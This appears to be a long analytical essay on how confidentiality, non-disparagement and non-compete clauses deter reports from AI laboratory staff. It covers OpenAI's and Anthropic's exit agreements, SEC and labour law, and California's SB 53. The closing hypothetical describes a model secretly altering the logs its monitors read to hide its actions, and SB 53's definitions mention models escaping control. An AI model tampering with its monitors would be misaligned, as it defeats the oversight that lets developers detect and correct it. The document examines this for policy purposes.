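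Under either account, chilling effects are stronger for some people than for others. *Chilling Effects and Unequal Subjects*, Levy's response to Penney, discusses this inequality. At a laboratory, an employee whose visa depends on the job would lose more by being dismissed than a colleague with citizenship, and a contractor may have fewer colleagues from whom to learn what is normal.

If employees weigh the risk of punishment before they report, the drafter should make punishment seem less likely by including examples and safe harbours, and limit the penalty for honest mistakes. If they follow what seems normal, the drafter has to consider what behaviour the policy makes seem normal. A policy with six pages of warnings about leaks and one footnote about regulators suggests that good employees do not go to regulators, however clear the footnote is. Psychologists distinguish norms about what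 people do from norms about what they approve of, and a policy can include both. For example, it could report that staff sent evaluators 140 test results last year and add that the head of research would rather see too many than too few.

Clear wording should help on both accounts, since Penney argues that people rely most on norms when they are uncertain. The accounts differ more on penalties. Halving the penalty should make an employee who weighs the risks more willing to speak up, but would do little for one who stays silent because her team does.

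### What non-compete clauses reveal

A non-compete clause is a promise not to join or start a competing business for some time after leaving a job. Some American states, including California, refuse to enforce most of these clauses, but employers there still use them. Researchers can therefore study how a clause affects people when courts won't enforce it.

*The Behavioral Effects of (Unenforceable) Contracts* (Starr, Prescott and Bishara, 2020) uses a national survey of about 11,500 people in the American labour force. Employees with non-competes changed jobs less often, and were more likely to move to a firm that did not compete with their old one, whether or not their state enforced the clauses. They looked for work and received offers at about the same rate as employees without non-competes, but even in non-enforcing states they often gave the clause as an important reason for declining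 a competitor's offer. Their beliefs about the likelihood of a lawsuit helped to predict whether they gave that reason.

In an earlier version of the study, Starr, Prescott and Bishara's *Noncompetes and Employee Mobility* (2018), over 40% of the employees said a non-compete had been a factor in turning down an offer from a competitor. Those who believed that their employer would sue and that a court would enforce the clause were nearly 60 percentage points more likely to turn an offer down because of it. But much of this difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for whether the employer had reminded the employee about the clause. A reminder was associated with a 39-point increase in the likelihood of turning an offer down because of the clause.

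These are survey answers, and the researchers did not assign the clauses or reminders at random. A company may remind only people who seem likely to leave for a rival. Cowgill, Freiberg and Starr, in *Clause and Effect*, avoided this problem with an experiment at two finance firms. They randomly varied whether the contract contained a non-compete, how prominent it was and how long it lasted, across roughly 14,000 job offers to freelance recruiters. Removing the clause increased movement between the competing firms by 36–52%, so the text of a contract can change behaviour even in short-term work.

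Every contract in the experiment also contained a non-disclosure agreement. The researchers found no evidence that removing the non-compete caused secrets to leak, and they could rule out even small effects. This is encouraging for an employer that wants to drop a broad restriction while keeping a narrower one, although a freelance recruiter's secrets are worth much less to a thief than model weights.

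Research on non-competes suggests that a broad clause may still deter staff from speaking up even if the laboratory explains its legal limits. Prescott and Starr (2024), in *Subjective Beliefs about Contract Enforceability*, found that employees tend to believe that even clearly unenforceable non-competes are enforceable, including their own. The law article *Deterring Unenforceable Terms* describes a more general version of this mistake, in which people think that signing a contract binds them to all of its terms, even unfair or unlawful ones. When Prescott and Starr told employees whether their own non-compete was enforceable, the information affected what they believed and what they expected to do, but an unenforceable clause still seemed to be a factor in whether they would take a new job.

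Many confidentiality agreements rely on a similar correction called a savings clause, which states that nothing in the agreement limits legally protected reporting. If employees react to it as they did to Prescott and Starr's information, it will help some of them, but less than narrowing the ban would. An employer that reminds staff about confidentiality, in annual training or at an exit interview, should name the permitted reports in the same message, because staff will otherwise hear about them only on the day they join.

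### What non-disclosure agreements reveal

Non-disclosure agreements are closer to the rules that matter for safety reports, and they are common. *Employee Non Disclosure Agreements and Corporate News* (Hostead, Huang and Pinto, 2025) cites an estimate that about 57% of American employees have signed one. It also cites research showing that these agreements often cover an employee's "general knowledge, skill, and experience", which goes well beyond trade secrets.

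From 2019, three American states barred employers from using these agreements to stop workers from talking about unlawful conduct. Sockin, Sojourner and Starr studied the effects on Glassdoor, a website where workers review their employers. Their working paper, *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2022), found that the laws reduced firms' average ratings by about 5%, for example from 4.0 stars to about 3.8. Reviews contained more negative material, and reviewers were less likely to conceal details about themselves when they criticised a firm. Workplace complaints to federal agencies also rose. The later journal version, *Nondisclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (2026), sets out a theory much like the model above, in which the legal risk of breaking an agreement makes workers less willing to share bad news.

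The rise in complaints to government agencies is probably the most relevant result for a laboratory, but changes in the agreements may not have caused all of it. Sockin and colleagues note that the new laws also strengthened protection against retaliation, so workers may have felt safer speaking, whatever their contracts said. Hostead and colleagues, who study employees who talk to journalists, suggest that the press and activists may also have made speaking seem less risky by drawing attention to non-disclosure agreements when the laws passed. If a laboratory quietly edited a clause on its intranet, its staff would get neither the extra legal protection nor the publicity.

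Silence also makes it harder for outsiders to judge an employer. *Non Disclosure Agreement and the Market for Talent*, a study of recruitment, argues that as non-disclosure agreements spread, the absence of bad news about a workplace, such as reports of harassment or safety hazards, reveals less and less about its quality. By the same reasoning, if a laboratory's staff have all signed a broad agreement, a lack of public complaints from them about a model is weak evidence that the model is safe.

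### Whether the findings apply to AI laboratories

These studies cover recruiters, people who review employers, and American workers in general, so applying them to an AI laboratory takes some guesswork. None of them varied the wording of a policy and then measured whether staff would report a dangerous model.

Education does not seem to make people much less likely to be deterred by a non-compete. In the 2018 paper, Starr and colleagues found that the share of people who blamed a non-compete for turning down a job offer was very similar across education levels. Among people who had ever signed one, about 30% said it had influenced at least one decision about changing jobs, compared with 40.7% of those with more than a bachelor's degree. A machine-learning researcher with a doctorate may still heed the contract, even if she can hire a lawyer more easily than most people.

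An employee who turns down a job because of an unenforceable non-compete has often made a mistake, because her old employer would lose in court. But an American laboratory can usually dismiss a researcher without going to court. A researcher who keeps quiet because she fears dismissal may therefore be judging her position correctly, and explaining contract law to her will not change her mind.

Laboratory staff may also have more to lose because of their unvested equity, but they are in demand and can often find another job quickly. Suppose that dismissal costs a researcher 100, with 70 in unvested equity and 30 in lost pay and disruption. If she quickly finds a new job, the 30 might shrink to 5. Under the vague rule, with its 15% chance of punishment, her expected cost is then 11.25, and she still keeps quiet. If the new employer also replaces half of her lost equity, the expected cost falls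 to 6 and she reports. So a good job market helps her mainly if new employers compensate her for the old equity and are willing to hire someone who reported her last employer.

Staying anonymous is harder too. Thousands of people could have written a harsh review of a large company, but if only five people have seen a test result, an anonymous report about it almost identifies its author.

The biggest difference may be in the value of reporting, because a worker who declines a better job gives up something for herself, while most of the benefit of a safety report goes to other people. Someone who believes that a model could kill thousands of people may care so much about reporting it that no ordinary penalty would stop her. Vague rules are more likely to silence an employee with a smaller worry, such as an odd log or a skipped test. These are also the problems that a laboratory could fix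 most easily if it heard about them early.

### Text against treatment

A sceptic could reply that few staff read the policies, and that staff learn what is safe by watching what happens to their colleagues. There is decent evidence for this. Starr and colleagues found that 67.4% of people who had ever signed a non-compete said it had never affected a decision about changing jobs, and nearly 9% said they had at some point signed one without knowing it. In Cowgill and colleagues' experiment with recruiters, many workers seemed unaware of the clause until the firm contacted them after the job ended. People cannot respond to a clause they have not noticed, and Penney's work suggests that when they are unsure, they look to other people first.

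If this is right, a laboratory that rewrites its policies but sidelines the next person to raise a concern will still deter safety reports. Staff might still report concerns at a laboratory with poor policies if it has a long record of thanking critics.

But the sceptic has to explain why removing one clause from the recruiters' contracts had such a large effect when everything else about the two firms stayed the same. The effect of reminders also counts partly against the sceptical view, because an employer can't remind anybody of a clause that isn't there. A worker who has forgotten her contract may read it closely once she has something to report or gets a letter from the legal department, and the wording can then stop her from reporting.

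A rule's wording also affects what colleagues learn when a laboratory disciplines someone. Suppose it dismisses a researcher for copying weights to a personal drive, which a rule specifically forbids. A colleague who plans to send a test result to an approved evaluator can see that her case is different, and her estimate of the risk to herself stays at 2%. If the laboratory instead dismisses him for failing to "handle information responsibly" and gives no details, she cannot tell how close her plan comes to what he did. Her estimate, already 15% under the vaguer rule, might reasonably double to 30%. Some OpenAI staff described this kind of fear after the dismissals of October 2026. A company may have good reasons to keep the details of a personnel case private, but it can usually say which rule the person broke. If the rule is specific, that will tell colleagues most of what they need to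 know.

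## What confidentiality and non-disparagement clauses may not forbid

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported that OpenAI was asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it. According to her article, as quoted by Willison, a former employee would break the agreement even by admitting that it existed.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In a follow-up for Vox, Piper showed how OpenAI obtained signatures. Its separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release of claims if they wanted to keep their vested equity, but in two cases the documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to review them, a company representative replied that OpenAI required a signature within seven days. Another asked for two more weeks and received a warning that refusing to sign "could impact your equity".

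Companies often pay departing staff to sign such agreements, and those who would rather speak freely can turn the money down. OpenAI instead required departing staff to sign in order to keep equity they had already earned. Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual".

One former employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer. OpenAI then changed its threat and told him he could not take part in future tender offers, in which a private company lets current and former staff sell their shares. There may be no other way to sell them for years, so OpenAI could have made his equity almost worthless without taking any of it. Its holding company's incorporation documents gave OpenAI full discretion over who could sell and let it reduce to zero the equity of anyone it dismissed.

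*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces some of the clauses. Departing staff who signed could not make disparaging or derogatory statements about OpenAI to anyone "in a manner reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". If they did, they were liable without limit for all damages the company might incur. They also had to keep the agreement's terms secret forever. The post includes an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed, some of whom had moved into AI policy or safety evaluation. If these people never criticised OpenAI, others could not tell whether they had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them.

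One former employee who signed the clause did not think it banned every criticism. She had moved to METR, and wrote under the post that she had assumed OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue somebody for saying something true and reasonable. As far as she could recall, the financial penalties had never affected her decisions, but she wanted a reputation for keeping agreements. After more recent legal advice, she thought the whole agreement was unlikely to be enforceable.

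Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity at stake, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. He has said he wanted to remain free to criticise the company. He still had to honour the confidentiality agreement he had signed when he joined.

### What the company took back

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised the day after Piper's first article. He wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision. Vox then published incorporation documents that contained the provision, which Altman had signed in April 2023. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, whose signature was on the separation letter, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier.

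Within a week of the first article, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not do so, whether or not they had signed, according to NBC Los Angeles. It also said it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and release former staff from existing ones, unless the clause was mutual, meaning that the company had also promised not to disparage the employee. It promised less about tender offers. A spokesperson told Vox that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked, and that the company did not expect this to change.

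The release emails caused confusion. Some stated that OpenAI did "not intend to enforce" the agreement, while others released the recipient only from the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. One person who received the narrower version noticed that it did not lift the duty to keep the agreement itself secret, so they did not mention the release publicly until human resources gave permission. The former employee at METR also pointed out that the agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both sides, so the legal effect of an email was unclear. A one-page document, signed by the company and listing every cancelled clause, would have avoided most of this.

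The release also did not let anyone reveal what they had seen at work. The same person at METR thought that confidentiality agreements had done more than non-disparagement clauses to keep people quiet about safety, because confidentiality agreements already covered any criticism based on inside knowledge. Removing a non-disparagement clause mainly frees people to voice opinions based on public information.

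### The "Right to Warn" letter

The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* appeared on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal. Thirteen current and former employees signed it, including Kokotajlo. The four signatories who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed it.

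The signatories asked AI companies for four commitments. Under the first, a company would not make or enforce any agreement that banned criticism over risks, or punish such criticism by "hindering any vested economic benefit". "Hindering" is broad enough to cover barring someone from selling shares as well as cancelling them.

The signatories also wanted a process for current and former staff to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation, and they wanted staff to be able to verify that it was anonymous. Saunders, one of the signatories, gives examples in *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*. A good process would send the concern to all the directors, a relevant regulator and a technical expert in government at the same time. A phone line to a single board member who can recognise the caller and may want to avoid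 embarrassment would not be enough.

The third request was for a culture of open criticism, in which staff could speak about risks, even to the public, as long as they protected trade secrets. Saunders distinguishes trade secrets, which would help a rival copy a system, from the much larger body of information that companies call confidential. If managers openly say at work that they do not care whether their system makes fair decisions, an employee could repeat this outside without revealing how the system works. The distinction helps less when the danger lies in the design itself, since an employee may have to describe a secret architecture to explain why it worries her.

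Finally, the signatories asked companies not to retaliate against people who published confidential information about risks "after other processes have failed". They accepted that staff should first use an adequate anonymous process, if one existed, and should not release more than necessary. A company has more reason to refuse this request than the others, because it cannot undo publication and may disagree that its process has failed. Saunders suggests a way to decide in advance what counts as failure. In his example, the company has 30 days to explain how it will address a concern, and an employee who hears nothing may then talk to a reporter. An employee who ignores a working process and posts a rant containing the company's intellectual property would get no protection.

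### Anthropic's agreements

Anthropic, like OpenAI, had secret non-disparagement terms. In 2024 McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, wrote that the company had routinely included such terms in severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States, but had never tied them to vested equity. He said that this routine use conflicted with Anthropic's mission, and that the company had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June. Anyone who had signed such terms could now say so, even if the agreement forbade it. Anthropic would still honour its existing obligations, for example under mutual agreements.

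Nanda, who left Anthropic in 2022 and later signed the "Right to Warn" letter, published the non-disparagement clause from his agreement. Each side promised not to make "any disparaging or untrue remark" about the other, so the clause covered even true criticism. A separate clause required secrecy about the agreement's existence. McCandlish expressed regret that some agreements had been unclear about whether people could reveal them, but Nanda's was fairly clear that he could not.

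The bargain was much fairer than OpenAI's, however. Nanda received a cash payment he could have refused, and Anthropic paid for an independent lawyer, who negotiated some changes. He wrote that he had undervalued his freedom to speak and had not seriously considered walking away. Anthropic later released him from both clauses at his request. His case suggests that even a well-advised employee with no equity at risk may promise silence, probably because the money is immediate and he cannot yet think of anything he will want to criticise.

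Both companies have since moved away from these clauses. NDTV reported that OpenAI told senators in 2024 it would enforce non-disparagement agreements only in specific cases. Transformer reported that by late 2025 Anthropic was preparing to publish its policy for raising concerns, as OpenAI had done. But the practice continued elsewhere in the industry, as the clause Andreas Kirsch signed at Google DeepMind in 2024 shows.

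### The legal limits

American employers may generally write confidentiality clauses, and no federal law bans every non-disparagement clause. Separate laws limit both by protecting certain people and reports.

| Law | Who is protected | What they may disclose | Wording that causes trouble |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Anyone, including former staff and contractors | Possible securities violations, directly to the SEC | A ban with no exception for the SEC; a duty to ask or notify the company; a waiver of rewards |
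| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Employees, contractors and consultants | Trade secrets, in confidence, to a government official or lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law | A confidentiality agreement with no notice of this right |
| National Labor Relations Act | Most private-sector employees, but not supervisors or contractors | Pay and working conditions, when acting with or for colleagues | A ban on discussing pay; a broad rule that deters joint complaints |
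| California Labor Code | Employees in California | Suspected violations of law, to an agency or a responsible superior; working conditions, to anyone | A policy that prevents such reports or keeps working conditions secret |
| California's Silenced No More Act | Employees and leavers in California | Unlawful acts in the workplace, to anyone | A non-disparagement clause without the required exception |

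The protections in this table may not cover an employee who thinks that a model is dangerous but lawful. Newer laws written for AI fill part of that gap.

### Reports to the SEC

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates financial markets and investigates companies that mislead investors. Its Rule 21F-17, in force since 2011, prohibits impeding anyone from contacting SEC staff directly about a possible securities violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement.

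Anonymous whistleblowers wrote to the SEC's chair on 1 July 2024 about a complaint they had filed against OpenAI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. They alleged that OpenAI's agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and to give up any government whistleblower reward, according to Law360's *SEC Urged To Investigate OpenAI For Anti-Whistleblower NDAs*. It was unclear whether those agreements were still in force. OpenAI insisted that its policy had never tried to bar disclosures to regulators, Transformer reported. In a letter to Altman that August, Senator Chuck Grassley (2024) asked for the revised agreements and a record of every request staff had made since 2023 to disclose information to federal authorities, including whether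 OpenAI had allowed each one.

The SEC had already punished similar terms at other companies. Its first case, in 2015, was against the engineering company KBR, which made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement that they could be dismissed for discussing the matter without the legal department's approval. KBR paid $130,000, although the SEC knew of no one the statement had stopped from reporting. In 2016 BlueLinx, a building-products distributor, paid $265,000 over severance agreements that required former staff to notify its legal department before disclosing certain information and to give up any SEC reward.

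The investment firm D. E. Shaw paid $10 million in 2023 over terms it imposed on staff. Its employment agreements banned them from disclosing confidential information to outsiders, with no exception for the SEC. Departing staff also had to state that they had filed no complaint with a government agency before they could receive deferred pay, which in some cases was worth millions of dollars. This case resembles OpenAI's exit terms more closely than the other two do, because the firm put a condition on money that people were already expecting.

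The ban on waiving rewards matters because an employee who has given up the reward is still free to report, but has much less reason to take the risk. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a successful case with penalties above $1 million. If it collected $20 million, a whistleblower could receive between $2 million and $6 million, which might make up for a lost career.

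The rule applies to private laboratories as well as listed ones, but it does not cover every safety concern. If a laboratory told investors that it tested every model for dangerous abilities, an engineer who knew it had skipped the tests could report a possible fraud. If it had made no such claim, she might have nothing to report under securities law.

### Why a duty to notify is an obstacle

A company can make a reasonable case for wanting advance notice of a report. With notice, it might fix the problem at once, correct a misunderstanding, or stop an employee from handing over a customer's data or legally privileged advice by mistake. Requiring notice also seems milder than a ban because it appears to allow the report.

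A duty to notify the company before reporting identifies an employee who might otherwise have stayed anonymous. It also gives the company time to dismiss her, cut off her access to the evidence or threaten to sue before she speaks to anybody. If an employee thinks there is a 2% chance that the company will identify and punish her for a report, having to announce it beforehand could easily raise her estimate enough to keep her quiet. A duty to notify the company afterwards also removes her anonymity. And an employee who reports without giving the required notice has broken a rule, which gives the company a reason to dismiss her.

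Requiring consent is worse, since the company can refuse. Either requirement also prevents the direct contact with the SEC that Rule 21F-17 protects. A laboratory can still invite staff to raise a problem internally first, if it makes clear that they may decline. It can also require notice of a subpoena from a private party in a lawsuit, as long as the clause does not cover requests from government agencies.

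### Trade secrets and the case for broad clauses

The employer's best argument for a broad confidentiality clause is that the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects only owners who take reasonable measures to keep their secrets. A laboratory that let its staff discuss a training method freely could have no claim under the Act if a rival later used the method.

A laboratory cannot list all its secrets in an employment contract, because researchers will discover some of them after the employee joins and a detailed list would itself be useful to a competitor. A clause that protects all unpublished technical information therefore has a legitimate purpose, even though it covers many facts of little value. Executives also have good reason to worry that somebody could release trade secrets and then claim to be a whistleblower.

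The same Act gives an employee immunity from liability under federal and state trade secret law if she discloses a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Because Congress created this exception in the same law that protects the secrets, repeating it in contracts should not make a laboratory's secrecy measures unreasonable.

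Employers must mention this immunity, or refer to a policy that explains it, in any agreement with staff that governs confidential information. A company that omits the notice can still sue the employee, but it cannot recover legal fees or "exemplary" damages, which for wilful theft can add up to twice the ordinary award. If a court awarded a laboratory $10 million for a wilfully stolen training method, the laboratory could lose up to $20 million in additional damages by omitting the notice.

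The immunity is narrower than a researcher may think. It does not stop her employer from dismissing her. It also does not apply when she shares a secret with METR or a journalist, or when she tells an official about a danger that involves no violation of law.

Trade secret law gives little support to non-disparagement clauses. A former employee who calls a published safety plan inadequate reveals nothing a rival could use. The clause serves to protect the company's reputation, and perhaps to end a bitter departure peacefully. The company may be willing to pay for that, but it does not need the clause to protect its models.

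### Rules that discourage staff from acting together

The National Labor Relations Act protects employees who act together over pay or working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. The National Labor Relations Board, which enforces it, can find a work rule unlawful even if the employer has never applied it. The Board has changed its test for such rules twice in the past decade.

In *Boeing* (2017), the Board upheld the aircraft maker's ban on using cameras, including phone cameras, on its premises. It weighed the rule's likely effect on employees' rights against the company's reasons, and found that the need to protect sensitive work justified the ban. It also sorted rules into categories, some of which would generally be lawful in any workplace. This helped employers predict which rules were lawful but also made broad wording easier to defend.

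*Stericycle* (2023) replaced this approach. The Board now asks whether an employee who depends on the job and is considering acting with colleagues could reasonably read the rule as forbidding such action. If so, the Board presumes the rule is unlawful. The employer can still defend it by proving that it serves a legitimate and substantial interest that a narrower rule could not.

A laboratory that bans photography throughout its offices would have a good chance of defending the ban under *Boeing*. But an employee might reasonably think that the ban stops her from photographing a broken fire door or a notice about unpaid overtime, so under *Stericycle* the laboratory would have to explain why it needed the full ban when one limited to screens, whiteboards and server rooms would protect the same secrets.

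In *McLaren Macomb*, also decided in 2023, the Board held that a hospital broke the law by offering laid-off workers severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms, whether or not it ever enforced them. That reasoning would cover many exit agreements at laboratories, though not those of supervisors.

*Stericycle* was still the Board's test at the start of 2026, but the Board could overturn it. Presidents appoint the Board's members, and in December 2025 the Senate confirmed two of President Trump's nominees. By custom the Board overturns a precedent only with three votes. A laboratory drafting rules in late 2026 would be wise to follow *Stericycle* anyway, because a rule that passes it should also pass any test that is easier on employers.

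Even the stricter test has limited value for safety reports. A group of engineers who complain that they must test models through the night is acting over working conditions, but a group that warns the public about a model's ability to design weapons may not be. In *Jefferson Standard* (1953), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television technicians who handed out leaflets attacking the quality of their employer's programmes without mentioning their labour dispute. Engineers who criticise a model in public would have a stronger claim if they explained how the problem affects their work.

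### California's limits

California's law matters more than other states' because OpenAI, Anthropic and many of their competitors are based there. Its Labor Code bars employers from adopting policies that stop staff from reporting what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, either to a government agency or to someone inside the company with authority to investigate or correct it. A separate section bars employers from making staff keep working conditions secret, but it does not let employees disclose trade secrets. An employee could probably tell a friend that her testing team was working 80 hours a week, but not which training method it was testing.

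Under the Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, an employer may not use a non-disparagement clause to stop an employee from discussing unlawful acts in the workplace, including harassment, discrimination and anything else she reasonably believes to be illegal. The contract must contain a sentence to that effect. The employer must also give a departing employee at least five business days to consider the agreement and tell her that she may consult a lawyer. OpenAI's seven-day deadline would have given exactly five business days in a week without a public holiday, which suggests that the minimum is too short for a decision about millions of dollars.

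### Whether a savings clause is enough

Most employers try to satisfy all these laws with a savings clause, a general sentence that preserves legally protected reporting. One sentence can cover many statutes in different states, including laws not yet passed, while a list may leave out the one an employee needs. If a dispute reaches court, a judge can also read the broad ban and the exception together.

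The employee has to read them together too, usually without a judge's training. Suppose a contract bans all outside disclosure "except as protected by law", and a researcher wants to report an unsafe but lawful model to the California Attorney General. To find out whether she may, she has to know which statutes apply, whether they cover her job, and how serious the danger must be, none of which is in the clause. Judging by Prescott and Starr's work on non-competes, even a good explanation of the law would not remove all the deterrence.

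Nanda's agreement with Anthropic shows how hard such a clause can be to interpret. It exempted any "protected disclosure" under Part IVA of the UK's Employment Rights Act 1996, as well as reports of crimes to law enforcement and of regulatory breaches to regulators. Part IVA covers some reports that a person's health or safety is in danger, even if no one has broken the law. An employee who thought the clause allowed him to report only lawbreaking could have stayed silent about a danger he was entitled to report. British law already voids any contract term that would prevent a protected disclosure, so this part of the clause served mainly to inform Nanda of a right he already had.

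The SEC's cases indicate roughly what regulators will accept. KBR replaced its statement with one that allowed staff to report possible violations of federal law to any government agency, naming several, including the SEC and Congress. In the new statement, KBR also told staff that they did not need the legal department's permission to report and did not have to tell the company. The SEC included this wording in its order, apparently with approval, and many employers have since copied it.

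Less complete exceptions have not prevented penalties. D. E. Shaw told staff in a 2017 policy that they could talk to regulators, but it left agreements that contradicted the policy in place for years and still paid the $10 million penalty. In 2024 J.P. Morgan's brokerage arm paid $18 million over settlement agreements that let customers answer questions from the SEC but did not allow them to contact it first.

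A laboratory can combine both approaches by naming the main agencies, permitting staff to contact them without reporting internally first or notifying the laboratory, and adding a general sentence to cover any law it has missed. The exception should come directly after the ban, in the same document, because someone who reads only the confidentiality section may miss an exception placed elsewhere. The laboratory should also narrow the ban itself, particularly where it has no secret to protect.

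A savings clause, such as "nothing in this agreement limits your legal rights", preserves only the rights that the law already provides. If a model is dangerous but lawful, and no statute protects a report about it, the clause does not give an employee permission to report the danger. A laboratory that wants such reports to reach it or a regulator has to add a promise of its own. It could, for instance, allow staff to tell a named government body about any serious risk they reasonably believe a model poses, whether or not the company has broken a law.

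## Laws that protect reports about AI risk

California's SB 53 gives some laboratory staff the right to report a dangerous model even if its developer has broken no law. No savings clause can create this right. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the law in September 2025, and its whistleblower provisions took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. European protection for reports about AI followed in August 2026. Congress has debated a federal law since 2025 but has not passed one.

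### What SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes safety duties on developers, such as reporting serious incidents to the state. It also adds whistleblower sections to the Labor Code, which protect certain staff who report a danger or a breach of those duties.

The law applies to any "frontier developer", meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A "large" frontier developer, which has further duties, is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. In January 2026 OpenAI was the only company publicly known to meet both tests, and xAI met the first, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. More companies have probably met the tests since, though developers often keep their computing figures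 private.

A frontier developer may not adopt, apply or enter into any staff rule or agreement that "prevents" a covered employee from making a protected report. Putting such a clause in a handbook therefore breaks the law, even if the developer never applies it. A court would presumably read the same sentence of the law as also banning retaliation itself. Its literal wording bans only rules that retaliate, but later subsections let an employee sue over how the developer treated her.

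The word "prevents" may not cover vague rules. A ban on showing test results to any outsider plainly prevents a report to the state's Attorney General, but a rule to "handle information responsibly" may only discourage one. An employee's lawyer could argue that the law still covers such a rule, because the Legislature told courts to interpret the law liberally and to consider the chilling effect on other covered employees when deciding whether to grant a temporary order against a developer. A laboratory can avoid this argument by naming the permitted reports in its policy.

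A covered employee is one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". These incidents include a theft of model weights that leads to injury or loss of property, a loss of control of a model that kills or injures somebody, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The Institute for Law & AI thinks a court could read the definition to include anyone with some responsibility for information security, or only the safety staff who work on catastrophic risk. A network engineer who controls access to the weights can't tell from the statute whether it covers her.

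An earlier version of the bill also protected contractors, but legislators removed that protection before the bill passed. Winshell (2025) reported in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Laboratories often use contractors to attack models in tests and evaluate the models' safety, so the law does not protect some of the people most likely to find a danger. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that a contractor who works full-time for one laboratory on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee.

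### How serious the danger must be

A covered employee may report that the developer has broken SB 53's safety duties, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. She needs reasonable cause to believe what she reports, but not proof.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a model, or use of it, will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in the value of the company's shares does not count as property damage.

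The incident must also take one of three forms:

- The model gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, the model carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- The model escapes the control of its developer or user.

The Institute for Law & AI notes that this definition would not cover the danger from a criminal directing a model to attack a hospital's computers, no matter how many patients might die. It would also not cover the danger from a model that was unusually good at changing people's political opinions.

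The threshold specifies how large the harm must be but is vague about how likely it must be. A flaw with a 1% chance of killing 10,000 people, which is 100 deaths on average, could qualify if 1% counts as a "material" risk. The statute does not specify whether it does. A flaw certain to kill 40 people could not qualify, nor could one that would kill hundreds in separate incidents.

### Where staff may report, and what happens next

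Under SB 53, a covered employee may report to the Attorney General, a "federal authority", somebody with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate, discover or correct the problem. She may also use the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline. The law does not define "federal authority", and the Institute for Law & AI warns that the term may not include members of Congress. The list does not include outside evaluators, journalists, or colleagues who have neither kind of authority.

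These reports are exempt from California's public-records law. The Attorney General may pass them to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity and public safety.

A large developer must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. Every month it must tell the reporter how its investigation is going and what it has done, so the channel has to carry messages both ways. At least once a quarter it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses of wrongdoing.

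Anyone on the covered staff who acts in good faith can use the internal channel, but protection from retaliation requires reasonable cause. An employee with a sincere but poorly grounded worry may therefore use the channel and have no claim under this section if the company identifies and fires her. SB 53 does not expressly forbid the company to look for her, and the Institute for Law & AI points out that she will be easier to find if only a few people can use the channel.

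Developers must also tell covered employees about their rights. They can keep a notice on display, with equivalent notices for new and remote staff, or send everyone a written notice each year and have them acknowledge it. The annual notice seems better, since the research on non-competes suggests that people respond to reminders.

An employee who sues over retaliation must first show that her report was, more likely than not, a contributing factor in the action taken against her. The developer must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. She can ask for an injunction while the case continues, and the developer cannot suspend the injunction by appealing. If she wins, the court may make the developer pay her lawyer's fees.

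State fines add little protection. A developer can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its safety duties, but the Institute for Law & AI puts the maximum penalty for violating the whistleblower protections at $10,000. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that amount in less than 11 minutes. An employee's lawsuit is a more serious threat to the company, if she can afford to bring one.

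### An engineer whose model deceives its monitors

Suppose an engineer at a large developer works on making models run faster. On 1 March she notices that a model in ordinary internal use has been altering the logs that its monitors read, apparently to hide what it is doing. She is alarmed but cannot show a risk that more than 50 people will be killed or seriously hurt.

She is probably not a covered employee, so she has no right under SB 53 to report the danger itself. But SB 53 preserves her rights under section 1102.5 of the California Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law to a government agency or a responsible superior. She therefore has to find something her employer has done wrong, rather than a fault in the model.

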